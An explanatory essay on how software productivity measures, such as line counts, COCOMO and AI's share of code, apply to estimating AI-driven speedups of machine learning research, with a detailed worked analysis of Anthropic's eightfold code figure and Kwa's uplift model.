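# What software productivity measurement teaches about measuring AI-driven speedups of machine learning research

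## What a productivity measure is and what AI developers report

Productivity is output divided by the input used to produce it. In software development, the input is usually working time. For example, a team of four people that finishes 40 changes to a program in a five-day week has a productivity of two changes per person per day. Output is hard to measure because one change may correct a spelling mistake and the next may replace a payment system. Software engineers and their managers have worked on this problem for about fifty years, using counts of code, units of size, delivery statistics and surveys.

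Companies that develop AI models use their current models to write code and run experiments for the next ones, and they have recently begun to publish estimates of how much this speeds up the work. Such an estimate is usually the ratio of productivity with AI to productivity without it. The company can observe productivity with AI, but it has to estimate what its staff would have produced over the same period without the AI tools.

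### Activity, output and outcome

Anything a company measures about its work is activity, output or outcome. Activity is what people do, such as the hours they work and the commits (saved sets of edits to code) they make. Output is what they produce, such as code, features or finished experiments. Outcome is what changes as a result, such as a service failing less often or a model getting better.

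Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude model delivered more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which programs call one another) by a factor of 1,000. Claude's sessions and the supervising engineer's hours were activity, the fixes were output, and the fall in errors was the outcome. The number of fixes per engineer would have been just as high if the fixes had not reduced errors.

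In machine learning research, the distance from output to outcome is often greater. Anthropic also describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents (models that work through a long task on their own, running code as they go) worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was based on the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, over 800 cumulative hours and with roughly $18,000 of computing. The hours were activity, while the experiments and the method that reached 97% were output. The outcome a developer wants is a better way of training its real models, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

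The choice of input matters here too. If the two researchers each worked forty hours, they recovered about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, against about 0.12 per agent-hour. The agents' figure would be far higher per hour of human time, because people did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. Neither ratio is quite fair, since the last points of a gap tend to be harder to recover than the first. But a figure that divides by human hours alone leaves out the compute, and this omission grows as agents do more of the work.

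### The path of a code change

Most software productivity figures come from records created as a code change moves from idea to release. A change might begin with a bug report, a customer's request, or a researcher's need for a new tool. An engineer, or an AI agent under an engineer's direction, writes the code and tries it out in a separate copy of the codebase, saving the work as a series of commits. The engineer then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the shared codebase. Automated tests run on the proposal, and one or more colleagues review the code, ask for corrections, and approve or reject it. Once the change is approved, it is merged into the shared codebase. The company then releases it by putting a new version into production, the live service or product that customers use. A release can include one change or several hundred, and it can happen minutes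 or months after the merge.

AI tools now work at several points on this path. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service.

A company's figure also depends on the stage at which it counts code. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the lines it merged in May 2026 to Claude, while its leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more. The higher estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which an engineer may run a few times and never put into production.

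Programmers and managers were already counting lines of code in the 1960s. In 1979, Allan Albrecht of IBM presented the function point, a unit that measures a program's size by what it does for its user rather than by the length of its code. DORA, the DevOps Research and Assessment programme, grew out of industry surveys in the mid-2010s. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, set out DORA's measures of how fast and how safely teams get changes into production. Google bought DORA the same year. In 2021, Forsgren and several co-authors published SPACE, a framework with five dimensions of developer productivity: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency.

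### The stages of machine learning research

Research on AI models also depends on code, but writing code is only part of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages, roughly following *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024).

A researcher might wonder whether stricter filtering of the training data would improve a model. In choosing ideas, she decides that this question deserves her time and the company's processors more than a dozen others do. To design the experiment, she writes and debugs the filtering code and collects or generates the datasets for training and testing. Running the experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but a large one also requires spreading the work over many machines, watching for signs of failure, and sometimes intervening during the run. To analyse the results,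 she plots them, looks for patterns across runs, and works out what they imply for the next idea.

Writing code takes up most of the design stage as Chan and colleagues define it. It is a smaller part of running experiments, where much of the work is supervising and fixing them. Analysis needs some code for plots and statistics, but the hard part is judging what an unexpected result means. Choosing ideas takes hardly any coding. Owen's 2024 interviews suggested that AI was most likely to speed up coding and debugging, so it would probably speed up some stages much more than others.

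Research tasks are not always divided in the same way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates the tasks of research scientists from those of research engineers. It assigns designing an experiment to the scientist and writing the code to implement it to the engineer. A claim that AI has automated "experiment design" could therefore refer to scientific judgement under this scheme and to coding under another, so anyone comparing two companies' figures has to check which is meant.

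A more detailed list avoids some of this. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The title refers to O\*NET, the database of occupations that American economists use. Under "Run", for instance, the paper lists monitoring training runs, keeping large processor clusters working and keeping the live service stable as separate tasks. Epoch AI split a task wherever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. Its researchers call the list a first attempt and expect to have missed tasks.

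### Three kinds of speedup

Because AI speeds up some parts of research more than others, an AI developer can have several different speedups. Coding uplift is how many times more code of a given kind a person produces per hour with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful work a researcher produces with AI, including both coding and non-coding work. Overall research speedup is how many times faster the developer makes AI progress with AI than without it, given that progress also depends on compute.

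A case from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that a researcher spends half her time on code and half on everything else, and that AI lets her write eight times as much code per hour while doing nothing for the other half. Her coding uplift is 8. Her research does not go eight times faster, because she now has eight times the code and the same amount of thinking, planning and writing to go with it. To combine the two, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function. It raises each kind of work to the power of its share of her time before AI, and multiplies the results:

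$$\text{researcher uplift} = 8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

The company's progress also depends on compute, since ideas need training runs to test them and the processors have not become any faster. Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, the suggestion that labour might enter progress with an exponent of about 0.55 and compute with the remaining 0.45. With compute unchanged,

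$$\text{overall research speedup} = 2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77$$

So the company could truthfully announce a speedup of 8 or of 1.77 on the same day. The exponent of one half is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the 0.55 is one researcher's rough estimate, so neither is a measurement. Other values would change the results, but the ranking holds as long as AI helps more with code than with the rest of the job and does not bring in more compute. On the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace takes a researcher uplift of about 3.5, or a coding uplift of about 12 if the gain comes from code alone.

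Kwa's researcher uplift is serial, meaning that an uplift of 3 is worth as much as having every researcher work three times as fast at everything. A parallel uplift of 3 is worth as much as having three times as many researchers working at the old speed. Extra people usually add less than extra speed because they have to coordinate and wait for one another's results, so readers can badly misunderstand a published figure that doesn't specify the kind of uplift.

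Figures from inside a company spread just as widely. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Scores on the company's index of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

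The two figures measure different quantities against different baselines. The figure of 12 compares a person's work with AI to the same person's work without it, whereas the figure of 1.9 compares the company with its own past, when it already had some help from AI. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. It treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had answered with little effort and because gains for individuals do not produce equal gains for the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

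### What developers publish, and who uses it

The figures that developers release about their own work are mostly of four kinds:

- Code volume, or how much code each engineer merges: at Anthropic, eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- AI's share of code, or the fraction of new code that AI wrote: half at Google, by a 2026 figure that Chan and colleagues cite.
- Staff estimates of how much more they produce with AI: a median of around four times in Anthropic's poll of 130 research staff in March 2026.
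- Ratings of AI's role in each piece of work: Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

Code volume measures output. AI's share of code describes who wrote that output, and it could be 80% whether the total had doubled or stayed flat. Staff estimates come closest to measuring researcher uplift. Ratings of AI's role describe how people and AI divide the work and don't measure the rate of production.

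AI developers use such evidence in their safety documents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a survey of how staff use its models, and METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report.

The figures also matter for safety thresholds, the levels of capability or speed at which a company has committed to taking further precautions. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the overall pace of its AI progress. According to the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical and safety document that accompanies a model), the company was "well short" of that threshold. After METR's assessment in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of its speed, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments (ETV Bharat,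 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Because the threshold concerns overall research speedup, a code count or staff poll has to be converted into an overall speedup before it can be compared with the threshold.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the public, independent evaluators and governments as the audiences outside the companies. Toner and colleagues point out that these audiences depend almost wholly on what developers choose to release. Policymakers could use the data to decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures and possibly publish only industry-wide totals.

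## Counting lines of code

Managers took to counting lines of code because a computer can do it in seconds from records the team already keeps, and the count does not depend on anyone's opinion. But two people can count the same week's work and get very different totals, because "a line" and "a line written" can each mean several things.

### What counts as a line

A physical line is one line of text in a source file. Most counting programs skip blank lines, and many also skip comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. A logical line is one complete instruction, however it is laid out. For example, a function call with six settings is one logical line, but it takes up eight physical lines instead of one if each setting gets its own line and the brackets take two more. Many teams run a tool that reformats all their code to a house style, so a new rule about line width can raise the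 physical count without changing what the program does.

Counting a week's work also requires choosing which changes to count. Version control software, which stores every commit, records an edited line as one line deleted and one line added. Suppose an engineer tidying part of a program deletes 500 unused lines, edits 30 and writes 120 new ones. She has added 150 lines and deleted 530, for a total of 680, and the program is 380 lines shorter. Her manager could report any of these four numbers as her output for the week.

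A count of merged lines covers only accepted pull requests, so it leaves out abandoned drafts and most throwaway scripts. If someone merges a function on Monday and replaces it on Friday, the count includes both versions.

### Lines as an estimate of effort

Cost models gave the line count a formal place in planning. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the American software engineer Barry Boehm published in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Its basic version estimates the effort a project will take from its size alone:

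$$E = a \times S^{b}$$

Here $E$ is effort in person-months and $S$ is size in thousands of delivered lines, without comments. Boehm derived the constants $a$ and $b$ from 63 finished projects. For a small team on familiar work, $a$ is 2.4 and $b$ is 1.05, so a program of 10,000 lines takes about 27 person-months. For software that must work within tight limits, such as the control system of an aircraft, $a$ is 3.6 and $b$ is 1.20, and the same 10,000 lines take about 57 person-months. Because $b$ is above 1, effort grows faster than size. Doubling the first program to 20,000 lines raises the estimate to about 56 person-months, slightly more than double.

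By this formula, the first team produces about 370 lines per person-month and the second about 175. The second team's lines were harder to write, so Boehm did not conclude that the team was half as good. The fuller versions of the model added fifteen ratings to adjust for such differences, including the reliability the customer required and the programmers' ability.

The formula estimates labour from lines of code, so it works only if each line of a given kind takes about the same labour. To preserve that relationship, Boehm's definition of "delivered" generally excluded test programs that the customer never received. COCOMO II, his and his colleagues' 2000 revision, also excluded the output of code generators (programs that write routine code from a short specification) because those lines took little effort.

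Code from an AI model breaks the link between line count and effort for much the same reason. If a model writes a program at twice the necessary length, COCOMO's estimate rises by a factor of about 2.07, although the extra lines may have taken nobody any time. Someone who uses the formula to estimate how many person-months the AI-assisted team's output would have taken without AI therefore counts the extra lines as work.

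### "Lines spent"

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) that lines of code should be regarded as "lines spent" and not as "lines produced". He also thought that counting lines was costly for a business because it encouraged programmers to write dull code. Somebody has to read, test and repair every line for as long as a program is in use, so if two programs do the same job equally well, the shorter one is usually better.

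The standard illustration is a story from Apple that Andy Hertzfeld, an engineer on the original Macintosh team, tells in *-2000 Lines of Code* on his website. In early 1982, the managers of Apple's Lisa computer project asked each engineer to fill in a form every Friday that included the number of lines of code written that week. Bill Atkinson, who wrote the Lisa's graphics software, had just replaced the part that handled irregular shapes. His new version was simpler, ran almost six times as fast and was about 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000 on the form. Hertzfeld recalls that after a few more weeks the managers stopped asking Atkinson to fill it in.

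Atkinson's net line count for the week was negative, and counting only added lines would still have given him little credit, because his new code was well written and therefore short. AI now does some work of this kind at AI companies. Anthropic cites long-deferred clean-up as an example of work its staff would not have done without Claude. A count of merged lines can therefore miss real gains, though most of the worry about AI is that such counts overstate them.

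Dijkstra's objection also depends on who reads, tests and repairs the code. If AI tools come to do most of this work, a long program will cost its owners less than it did in 1988. That had not happened at Anthropic by mid-2026, when the company reported that human review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

### Jones's paradox

Capers Jones, who studied programming productivity at IBM in the 1970s, found that counting lines of code is a faulty measure when a team moves to a higher-level programming language, even if nobody writes a wasteful line. Each line of assembly language corresponds to roughly one processor instruction, but a line in a high-level language can do the work of several, so the same program is much shorter.

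The first two rows below use invented figures to show the effect. Both teams write the same program, and each spends five months on work other than coding, such as agreeing on the requirements and writing the manual.

| Version | Lines | Months of coding | Months of other work | Total months | Lines per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly language | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 667 |
| High-level language | 2,500 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 333 |
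| High-level language, with AI | 5,000 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 909 |

The second team finishes in half the time, but its lines per month also fall by half. Both teams write 1,000 lines per month while coding, but the first spreads its five months of other work over 10,000 lines and the second over only 2,500. Jones argued that a manager who compared languages by lines per month would keep the worst one.

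The third row adds a case that Jones did not have to consider. An AI model writes the high-level version at twice the length, and coding takes half a month. Lines per month are 2.7 times the second team's, but the program is ready only 1.36 times as fast, and the remaining factor of two is padding. When programmers moved to better languages, line counts understated the gain because programs got shorter. With AI, they will tend to overstate it, because programs get longer and the work that AI does not speed up produces few lines.

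The problem Jones originally described can still occur. A team that uses AI to replace its own code with calls to an existing library, or to move a program to a more compact language, will see its line count fall as its work speeds up.

### Anthropic's eightfold figure

In June 2026, Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the code its "typical engineer" merged per day, the most discussed line count of the year.

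The body of Anthropic's article compares code per day with 2024, while the introduction compares code per quarter with 2021–2025. Lines merged per engineer per day were flat from 2021 to 2024, so using any of those years as the baseline gives the same multiple. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, so including that year raises the baseline and lowers the multiple. For example, if 2025 had averaged 1.75 times the old level, eight times the 2024 level would be only about seven times the five-year average. The 2024 baseline is safer to quote.

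The figure is the average amount of code merged per active contributor, although the word "typical" suggests a median engineer. In its chart, Anthropic counts anyone who merged code in the previous twelve months as an active contributor, so a salesperson who fixed one web page last autumn counts as much as an engineer who merges every day. If AI tools have encouraged more people outside engineering to try coding, they have probably pulled the average down. If occasional contributors have stopped, the average has gone up even if everyone else's work stayed the same. The drop in occasional contributors would have to be very large to explain a factor of eight, and Anthropic was hiring fast at the time.

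The eightfold figure, like any per-person figure, leaves out compute, and Anthropic was using a lot of it by the spring of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* describes figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. In April 2026, the first month of the quarter that the eightfold figure covers, the value of Anthropic's own Claude use at customer prices exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. The real cost was lower, because customer prices include a profit margin.

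Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because a line count measures quantity and not quality, but it takes the rise as evidence of some acceleration. Estimating how much faster the research itself went is a separate calculation that requires assumptions about the value of code.

The listing documents also report that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. This may not be the same measure as in June, when Anthropic counted lines merged per contributor rather than the volume of code "contributed" per engineer. If it is the same, it grew more than fivefold in a single quarter. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company does not define a contribution, which could be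 a line, an edit or a set of changes. Anthropic also does not disclose how much of the generated code reaches production without human correction, and it warns investors that outsiders have not verified several of its operating figures.

The gap between the line count and the staff's own estimates is also growing. The March poll gave a median of around four times, while the line count for that quarter was 5.8 times its old level. The October estimate was about 12 times, just after the quarter in which the count passed 45 times its old level. The polls asked different groups and are weak evidence. But staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so a count nearly four times their estimate is a poor guide to how much more they are getting done.

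### AI's share of the code

The other popular figure is the share of code that AI wrote. The shares that Anthropic and Google publish have risen quickly, but they are shares of different things.

| Company | Date | AI's share | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production |
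| Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions" to the codebase |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code, subject to engineers' approval |

The Google figures come from a statement by the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 22 April 2026. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports them alongside a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Sonar's 1,149 respondents, who wrote code or managed people who did, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That wording includes functions a programmer wrote herself while accepting a few AI suggestions, which Google's term "generated" may or may not include.

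Even within one company, the figure depends on which code is counted. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses the leaders' broader estimate, and the text explains how it differs from the measured 80%. A reader who saw only that headline in June and then the September figure would conclude that nothing had changed in three months.

The share of merged code written by AI doesn't measure speed. An engineer who used to write and merge 100 lines a day might still merge 100, with Claude writing 80 of them while she uses the time saved to check its work.

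The share and the volume can be checked against each other. If the old amount of merged code per person is 1, the amount in the second quarter of 2026 was 8. Claude's share was over 80%, so the part not attributed to Claude was at most 20% of 8, or 1.6. Read literally, this means people at Anthropic might have been writing up to 60% more code by hand than before they had AI agents, while Claude wrote several times as much again. Few people at the company would say this describes their work. One employee Anthropic quotes had not written any code in about five months.

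Anthropic explains most of the puzzle in a footnote. Its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's lines, so the unattributed part includes them, along with automatically generated code and other files that no person typed. The true amount of handwritten code per person was therefore below 1.6, perhaps far below, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how far. The 2024 baseline of 1 presumably included some automatically generated code too.

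The same calculation gives a stranger result for the third quarter. If volume per person was 45 times the old level and Claude's share was over 90%, up to 4.5 times the old volume came from something other than Claude. The unattributed part would be below the old level only if Claude's share were above about 98%, which "over 90%" allows. Otherwise, attribution gaps grew with the volume, automatically generated files multiplied, or the company measured Claude's share in changes and the volume in lines. Auditors of such figures should ask for the unattributed code broken down into handwritten, generated and unknown.

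Pichai told the Big Technology Podcast in October 2026 that the share of Google's code written by AI had become "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code, as Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, he pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its Gemini 4 model, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed about a third fewer. This is better evidence than a share because it concerns what engineers got done and whether their changes had to be reversed. But it is a before-and-after comparison over four weeks, and it can't separate Argon's effect from whatever else changed at Google that month. Some changes from the fourth week had also had little time to fail.

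### Verbosity

Padding is the old problem with line counts that is most likely to return with AI. A programmer at IBM in 1975 who wanted to look productive had to type the extra lines, whereas an AI model adds them unprompted. It may add padding such as long explanatory comments, checks for errors that cannot occur, duplicates of existing functions, and tests that check very little. Counting logical lines excludes the comments and extra spacing but still includes the rest.

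The best direct evidence comes from a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers worked on issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) in projects they knew, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each issue. Ten of the developers completed issues both with AI allowed and without it. Their pull requests added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

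Across the whole trial, the developers took about 20% longer on the issues where they could use AI. If the ten developers were like the rest, they added about 1.8 times as many lines in 1.2 times the hours. A manager who tracked lines per hour would then have recorded a gain of about 50%, even though the work took longer.

The interval is wide because ten developers is a small group. The models of early 2025 are also far behind those of 2026. Despite these limits, applying the central estimate to Anthropic's figure would reduce it from eight times to about 4.4 times, and the ends of the interval would give 6.6 and 3.1 times.

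Kwa gives a reason to think that verbosity explains less of the recent growth than these calculations suggest. On Anthropic's quarterly chart, code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Verbosity might explain all of the first rise, to 2.5 times. The further 3.2-fold rise is much harder to explain that way, because Claude was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025 and, in his experience, its newer models are not much wordier than the ones before.

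The weak point is the assumption that verbosity stays constant as the volume of code grows, which Kwa acknowledges may not hold. Engineers who merge eight times as much code cannot read it all as closely as they used to, so they are less likely to notice when 300 lines could be 90. If so, faster coding itself makes the code longer, and code from later quarters would contain more padding than code from earlier ones. The jump to 45 times in the third quarter makes this a bigger concern than it was in June.

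Anthropic's other defence is that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. Engineers there therefore have no reason to pad their code on purpose, the kind of inflation that Atkinson's managers risked. But this does not prevent padding that comes from the model's own habits.

Anthropic could settle much of this with its own records. It could randomly sample merged code from 2024 and from each quarter since, then have a model delete as many lines as it can from each sample while the program still passes its tests. If the recent samples shrink to 50% of their length and the 2024 samples to 80%, recent code is 1.6 times as verbose, and the company can divide its headline figure by 1.6. The tests would need to come from outside the samples, because weak tests that arrived with the code would let the model delete lines that matter. People would also have to check some of the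 deletions by hand, since a model may be slow to recognise padding of the kind it writes itself.

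## Estimating research speedup from a code count

Even with the padding removed, a line count measures only code, and research involves more than code. In July 2026, Kwa published a note on METR's website estimating how much more research people at Anthropic get done if they merge eight times as much code. He estimates a researcher uplift of about 2.8 if every new line is worth as much as an old one. His central estimate is about 2.5, because he thinks some new lines are worth less.

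### The model

A researcher has a fixed number of working hours, which she divides between coding and everything else, such as planning experiments, interpreting results and writing them up. AI speeds up her coding and leaves the rest as it was. Kwa's model has five quantities:

- $a$ is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI.
- $g$ is her coding uplift, a gain per hour of coding.
- $s$ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how well one kind of work can replace the other.
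- $M$ is the amount of code she now produces, as a multiple of the old amount.
- $U$ is her researcher uplift.

If $s$ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra thinking. If $s$ is large, she can make up for less thinking with more code, for example by running every version of an experiment instead of working out which one to run. The Cobb-Douglas formula is the case where $s$ is 1.

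Anthropic has published only $M$, which can differ from $g$ because people change how they use their time. A researcher who codes much faster may spend fewer hours coding because thinking now limits her progress, or more hours because an hour of coding now achieves more.

Let $N$ be her other work as a multiple of its old amount. Her uplift is then

$$U = \left[a\,M^{r} + (1-a)\,N^{r}\right]^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{s-1}{s}$$

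If she now spends a share $x$ of her time on code, then $M = gx/a$ and $N = (1-x)/(1-a)$. For example, if $g$ is 8 and she cuts her coding from half her time to a quarter, she produces four times as much code and 1.5 times as much of everything else.

Kwa assumes that she chooses $x$ to make $U$ as large as possible. At the best split, one more minute of coding adds exactly as much as one more minute of other work, since otherwise she could gain by moving minutes across. Setting the two gains equal gives

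$$a^{1-r} g^{r} x^{r-1} = (1-a)^{1-r}(1-x)^{r-1}$$

Because $1-r = 1/s$, raising both sides to the power $s$ turns this into $a g^{s-1}/x = (1-a)/(1-x)$. Let $D$ stand for $a g^{s-1} + 1 - a$. Then $x = a g^{s-1}/D$, so $M = g^{s}/D$ and $N = 1/D$. Putting these into the formula for $U$ leaves $U = D^{1/(s-1)}$, or in full

$$U = \left[a\,g^{s-1} + 1 - a\right]^{1/(s-1)}, \qquad M = \frac{g^{s}}{U^{s-1}}$$

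The exponent $1/(s-1)$ is undefined at $s = 1$, but as $s$ approaches 1, $U$ approaches $g^{a}$ and $M$ approaches $g$. In this limit, the share of time spent coding stays at $a$, and $U = M^{a}$.

With $M = 8$ and $a = 0.5$, the second formula becomes $g^{s} = 4g^{s-1} + 4$, which can be solved for $g$ at any $s$. At $s = 2$, for example, $g^2 = 4g + 4$, so $g \approx 4.83$ and $U \approx 0.5 \times 4.83 + 0.5 \approx 2.91$.

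| $s$ | Share of time now spent coding | $g$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 114 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 23.3 | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 32% | 12.5 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 70% | 5.7 | 2.86 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.8 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 95% | 4.2 | 3.07 |

### Why the estimate barely moves

The coding uplift in this table varies by a factor of 27, while the researcher uplift stays between 2.56 and 3.07. If code and thinking are hard to substitute for each other, the researcher spends little time coding and many hours thinking, so she must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If they are easy to substitute, she codes nearly all day and needs only a modest speedup to produce the same amount.

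For values of $s$ near 1, Kwa's approximation is

$$\ln U \approx a \ln M + a(1-a)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](s-1)$$

The squared term is the gain from moving time towards the work that now yields the most. The subtracted term reflects that a higher $s$ implies a smaller $g$ for the same amount of code. The two cancel when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$. At $M = 8$ the bracket is only 0.08, so moving $s$ from 1 to 2 changes the estimate by about 2% in the approximation and 3% in the exact formula. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to the value of $M$ at which $s$ has the least effect.

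If code and other work are perfect complements ($s = 0$), they have to grow in step, so the amount of code can't rise eightfold when $a$ is a half. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double her other work by spending all her hours on it, and she would have a use for only twice as much code. In general, code can grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-a)$, so an eightfold rise would require her to have spent at least seven-eighths of her time coding before AI.

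Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum of 0.5 for $s$, because he doubts that coding uplift at Anthropic was above 23 or that its contributors spent less than 17% of their time coding. METR (2026) provides some outside evidence on $g$. It had an AI judge estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code sessions would have taken without AI. For seven of METR's technical staff, the time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Capping $g$ at 13 would put $s$ at roughly 0.7 or higher. These savings cover only tasks that people chose to give to AI, so they probably overstate the speedup on code in general.

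Evidence from ordinary software development points to a much lower $s$. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows it. They studied the steps from code to release, not the balance between coding and research. But if 0.25 applied at Anthropic, eight times the code would require a coding uplift of about 270, with coding taking up 1.5% of people's time. These figures are implausible, so either researchers can substitute code for thinking more easily than developers can substitute it for review, or much of the extra code was worth less than the model assumes.

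Time records would help decide this. Suppose coding had fallen from 50% of researchers' time to 30% while code output rose eightfold. Then $g$ would be $8 \times 0.5/0.3$, or about 13, which implies an $s$ of about 0.67 and a $U$ of 2.80. Anthropic has not published these time shares.

Kwa also concludes that code output is a better starting point than coding uplift. If we knew only that $g$ is 8, $U$ could be 2.2 at $s = 0.5$ or 4.5 at $s = 2$. Output is more informative because it already reflects how people have rearranged their time, provided they did so sensibly.

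### Other values of the coding share and the code multiple

Kwa keeps $a$ at 0.5 throughout but says a more thorough analysis should vary it. Varying $a$ affects $U$ much more than varying $s$ does. The table shows $U$ for other coding shares and for two other amounts of code.

| Code multiple $M$ | Coding share $a$ | $U$ at $s = 0.5$ | $U$ at $s = 1$ | $U$ at $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
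| 8 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 4.31 | 4.29 | 4.50 |
| 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 2.10 | 1.97 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 3.68 | 6.71 | 12.2 |

With eight times the code and $s = 1$, the uplift is above 2 only if $a$, the share of time people spent coding before AI, is more than a third. That share may well have been 70% for an engineer who keeps the training clusters running and 30% for a scientist who mostly plans and interprets experiments. Anthropic's count averages over everyone who merges code, so the right $a$ depends on who those people are.

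The last row treats Anthropic's figure for the third quarter of 2026 as comparable with the eightfold one. This far from 7.4, the uplift depends heavily on $s$, and the model only places it between 3.7 and 12. Keeping $g$ below Kwa's ceiling of 23 would also require $s$ to be at least 2, which would mean coding uplift rose from about 4.8 to about 23 in a single quarter. It seems more likely that a line of code was worth less in the third quarter than in the second.

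### Whether a new line is worth an old one

The formulas treat all lines as equally valuable. Kwa divides the eightfold figure by 1.83 to allow for verbosity, which leaves about 4.4 times the code and an uplift of about 2.1 at $s = 1$. The ends of the confidence interval for verbosity give uplifts of about 2.6 and 1.8. With $a = 1/2$, the uplift falls to 2 if the real increase in code is fourfold, half the published figure.

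New code can also be concentrated in work that matters less. Kwa's second model splits code into low-stakes code, such as a throwaway plotting script, and high-stakes code, such as a change to a large training run. He assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI made the script eight times faster to write, it would make the change to the training run twice as fast to write. He also treats the two types as poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The eightfold total counts every line equally, but the value of the code rises by less than eight times because most of the added lines are low-stakes.

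| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speedup, low-stakes | Speedup, high-stakes | $U$ as published | $U$ with consistent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 | 2.76 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 | 2.40 |

The last column corrects an inconsistency in Kwa's appendix. He uses one number both for the low-stakes share of coding time and for the weight of low-stakes code in the value formula. At an elasticity of 0.5, these are equal only when both are one half. For example, a researcher whose formula gave low-stakes code a weight of 90% would do best to spend 75% of her coding time on it. If almost all code were low-stakes, there would in effect be one kind of code and $U$ should approach 2.83, but the published values move away from it. Weights that match the time shares give a range of 2.40 to 2.76,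 against the published 2.33 to 2.66, so the uplift stays above 2 either way. Kwa warned that Claude had checked his mathematics but no other person had.

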